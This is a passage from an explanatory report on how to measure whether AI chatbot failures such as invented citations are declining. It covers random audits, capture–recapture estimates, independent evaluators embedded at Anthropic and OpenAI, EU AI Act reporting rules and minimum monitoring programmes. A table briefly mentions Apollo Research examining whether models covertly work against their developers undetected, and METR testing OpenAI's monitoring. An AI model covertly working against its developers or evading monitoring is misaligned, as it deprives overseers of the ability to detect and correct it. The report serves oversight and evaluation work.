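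This share depends on how often users notice failures and how often they report the ones they notice. In the hypothetical chatbot example, reports of invented citations fell from 40 in one quarter to 20 in the next. Suppose the chatbot gave a million responses with citations each quarter, and audits of 5,000 of them per quarter found 100 failures in the first and 98 in the second. There were then about 20,000 failures in the first quarter and 19,600 in the second, so the share that users reported fell from 0.2% to about 0.1%.

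Reports halved because the share of failures that were reported fell to about 51% of its earlier value (95% interval 28% to 93%). The main question is the failure rate, which the audit measures directly, but estimating the reported share makes reports more useful between audits. If that share has been steady for two years, a sudden drop in reports is better evidence of improvement than it would be if the company had never measured the share.

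Without a random audit, an analyst can use the overlap between two incomplete lists of failures. Ecologists developed this method, capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one source finds *n₁* failures, another finds *n₂*, and *m* appear on both lists, then:

> estimated total = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*

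Suppose users report 120 separate failures in a month, a group of outside testers with access to the same conversations finds 200, and 12 are on both lists. Users reported 12 of the testers' 200, or 6%. If they also reported 6% of all failures, there were 120 / 0.06 = 2,000 failures in total. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 12 matches. A standard correction for small samples gives 1,870, with an interval from about 1,000 to 2,800.

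The calculation assumes that failures on one list are no more likely than other failures to be on the second list. This assumption is usually wrong because both sources find obvious failures more often than subtle ones. In the example below, each year has 2,000 failures, but more of them are subtle in the second year. Users report 20% of obvious failures and 1% of subtle ones, while an automatic check finds 60% and 5%.

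| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures | 500 | 200 |
| Subtle failures | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| On the users' list | 115 | 58 |
| On the automatic list | 375 | 210 |
| On both lists | about 61 | about 25 |
| Estimated total | 710 | 489 |

Both estimates are much too low, and together they show a 31% decline that never happened. Estimating obvious and subtle failures separately would fix this here, but only if someone can tell them apart. A random audit is safer because the sample doesn't depend on how obvious a failure is, though the labellers still have to recognise the subtle ones.

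### Who can check

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. The METR staff have company laptops and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and publish their conclusions.

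Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls within them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, according to Sizov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

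Redaction can remove most of the evidence while leaving the conclusion. Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR disclosed this and described what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't redo the analysis.

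OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table also uses details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
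|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months. Two public reports. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid. Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee gets the unredacted version |
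| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets its priorities within that run. The two organisations also plan a test of OpenAI's monitoring |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

This is less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research also needs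 formal confirmation from OpenAI, or independent evidence, before it can publish what OpenAI employees tell it, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

None of these assignments involves measuring how often a failure affects the public. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and internal use. Transluce's assignment is the most relevant, because a vendor's claim that a failure is declining is worth little if the vendor's tests miss that failure. Six weeks is too short to observe a trend, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027.

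To verify a decline, an assessor needs to control the sample. The company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of responses, a code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. The assessor could then use a public source of random numbers to pick the responses to check. The assessor would also compare the list with server logs to look for omissions, and relabel many responses that the company had passed. If the company reports a failure rate of 0.5% and the assessor finds no failures in 600 passed responses, missed failures could still add 0.5 percentage points. Finding none in 3,000 would reduce that to 0.1 points.

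Who pays the evaluators matters less than who controls the sample, but payment can still weaken their independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies have provided it with access and free use of their models. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

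### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after release for only some systems. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

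Articles 72 and 73 were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect before those dates. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

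A tool that helps judges research the law would generally be high-risk, but an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because it invents citations. Most invented citations would also be far too minor to count as serious incidents.

Neither article requires a provider to publish exposure figures. The Digital Services Act comes closest, by requiring online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, but that figure doesn't show how many people asked for sources. So the incident reports will give counts without a suitable denominator, and the counts will probably be unstable at first while companies learn what to report. A fall from the first year to the second would be weak evidence that AI had become safer.

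### Objections to permanent monitoring

Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships. Sentinel's approach avoids much of the problem, since records stay where they are and only totals leave. Balendran and colleagues also suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can infer whether they include a particular record. A common setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to a count. If the audit found 100 failures, chance alone would give that count a standard deviation of about 10, so the added noise would hardly matter. Someone inside the company still has to read some conversations. Excluding users who refuse this could bias the rate, so the company should publish what share of traffic it excludes.

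The cost is modest for a large company. If checking a response takes five minutes, checking 1,000 a week takes 83 hours, or about two full-time jobs. A start-up might find that hard to afford, but it could check fewer responses and make weaker claims. Using a judge for the first pass also reduces the work, if people label a random subset.

Companies that don't want competitors to know how much people use each product can publish an index instead of the real number. If the index of requests for sources rises from 100 to 240 while the failure rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, the number of failures has risen by 44%, since 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44. Anyone can calculate that without knowing the actual number of requests. An outside assessor should check the index against the logs.

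The hardest objection to answer is that publishing failures penalizes companies that audit themselves, because they will have embarrassing numbers to report while competitors that never check will have none. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR has raised this concern about disclosure rules in general and suggests that companies could share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This reduces the penalty for honesty, but the public learns less.

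It is better to judge companies by the upper end of the confidence interval for their failure rate, because checking fewer responses then makes the published figure worse. A company that finds no failures in 300 responses can claim only a rate below 1%, while one that finds none in 3,000 can claim a rate below 0.1%. This works only if customers or regulators require the figure from every company, and if outsiders test whether the labellers are missing failures.

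### A minimum programme for a vendor

This version is for invented references in one chatbot service.

1. Before the first quarter begins, publish the definition, the smallest fall that matters, the analysis plan and the schedule of results.
2. Every week, draw 1,000 responses at random from all requests for sources, across free and paying users and every model in service.
3. Have people who don't know the date or model check each reference against the same bibliographic indexes. Include 50 archived responses in each batch.
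4. When a new model arrives, keep a random 5% of users on the old one until each group has about 5,000 labelled responses, or more if the failure rate is below 1%.
5. Every quarter, publish the exposure index, the number of responses checked, the failure rate with its interval, and the number of real references per request.
6. Publish the number of verified complaints and the estimated share of failures that users reported.
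7. Keep a public log of changes to models, system prompts, search tools, judges and complaint forms.
8. Announce a decline only after the sequential test raises an alarm and a fresh sample confirms a fall of the promised size.

### A minimum programme for an outside body

A university group, a library consortium or a regulator could run the first five steps without a vendor's cooperation.

1. Write a set of citation requests, keep most of them private, and publish the scoring rules.
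2. Run the requests every month on the most widely used models, several times each and on different days. Include an open model whose files the group keeps, to detect changes in the test.
3. Every quarter, draw a random sample of new papers or court filings and look up every reference. Save a copy of each search result.
4. Survey authors about which models they use, so that the test results can be weighted by actual use.
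5. Publish every round on schedule, including rounds that show no change or a rise.
6. If a vendor grants access, choose the random sample independently and relabel at least 3,000 responses that the vendor passed.
7. Before starting, get written agreement that the vendor can't redact the number of failures, the number of responses checked or the sampling method. Disclose all other redactions.
8. Return at least once a year with the same definition, because one visit can measure a rate but not a decline.
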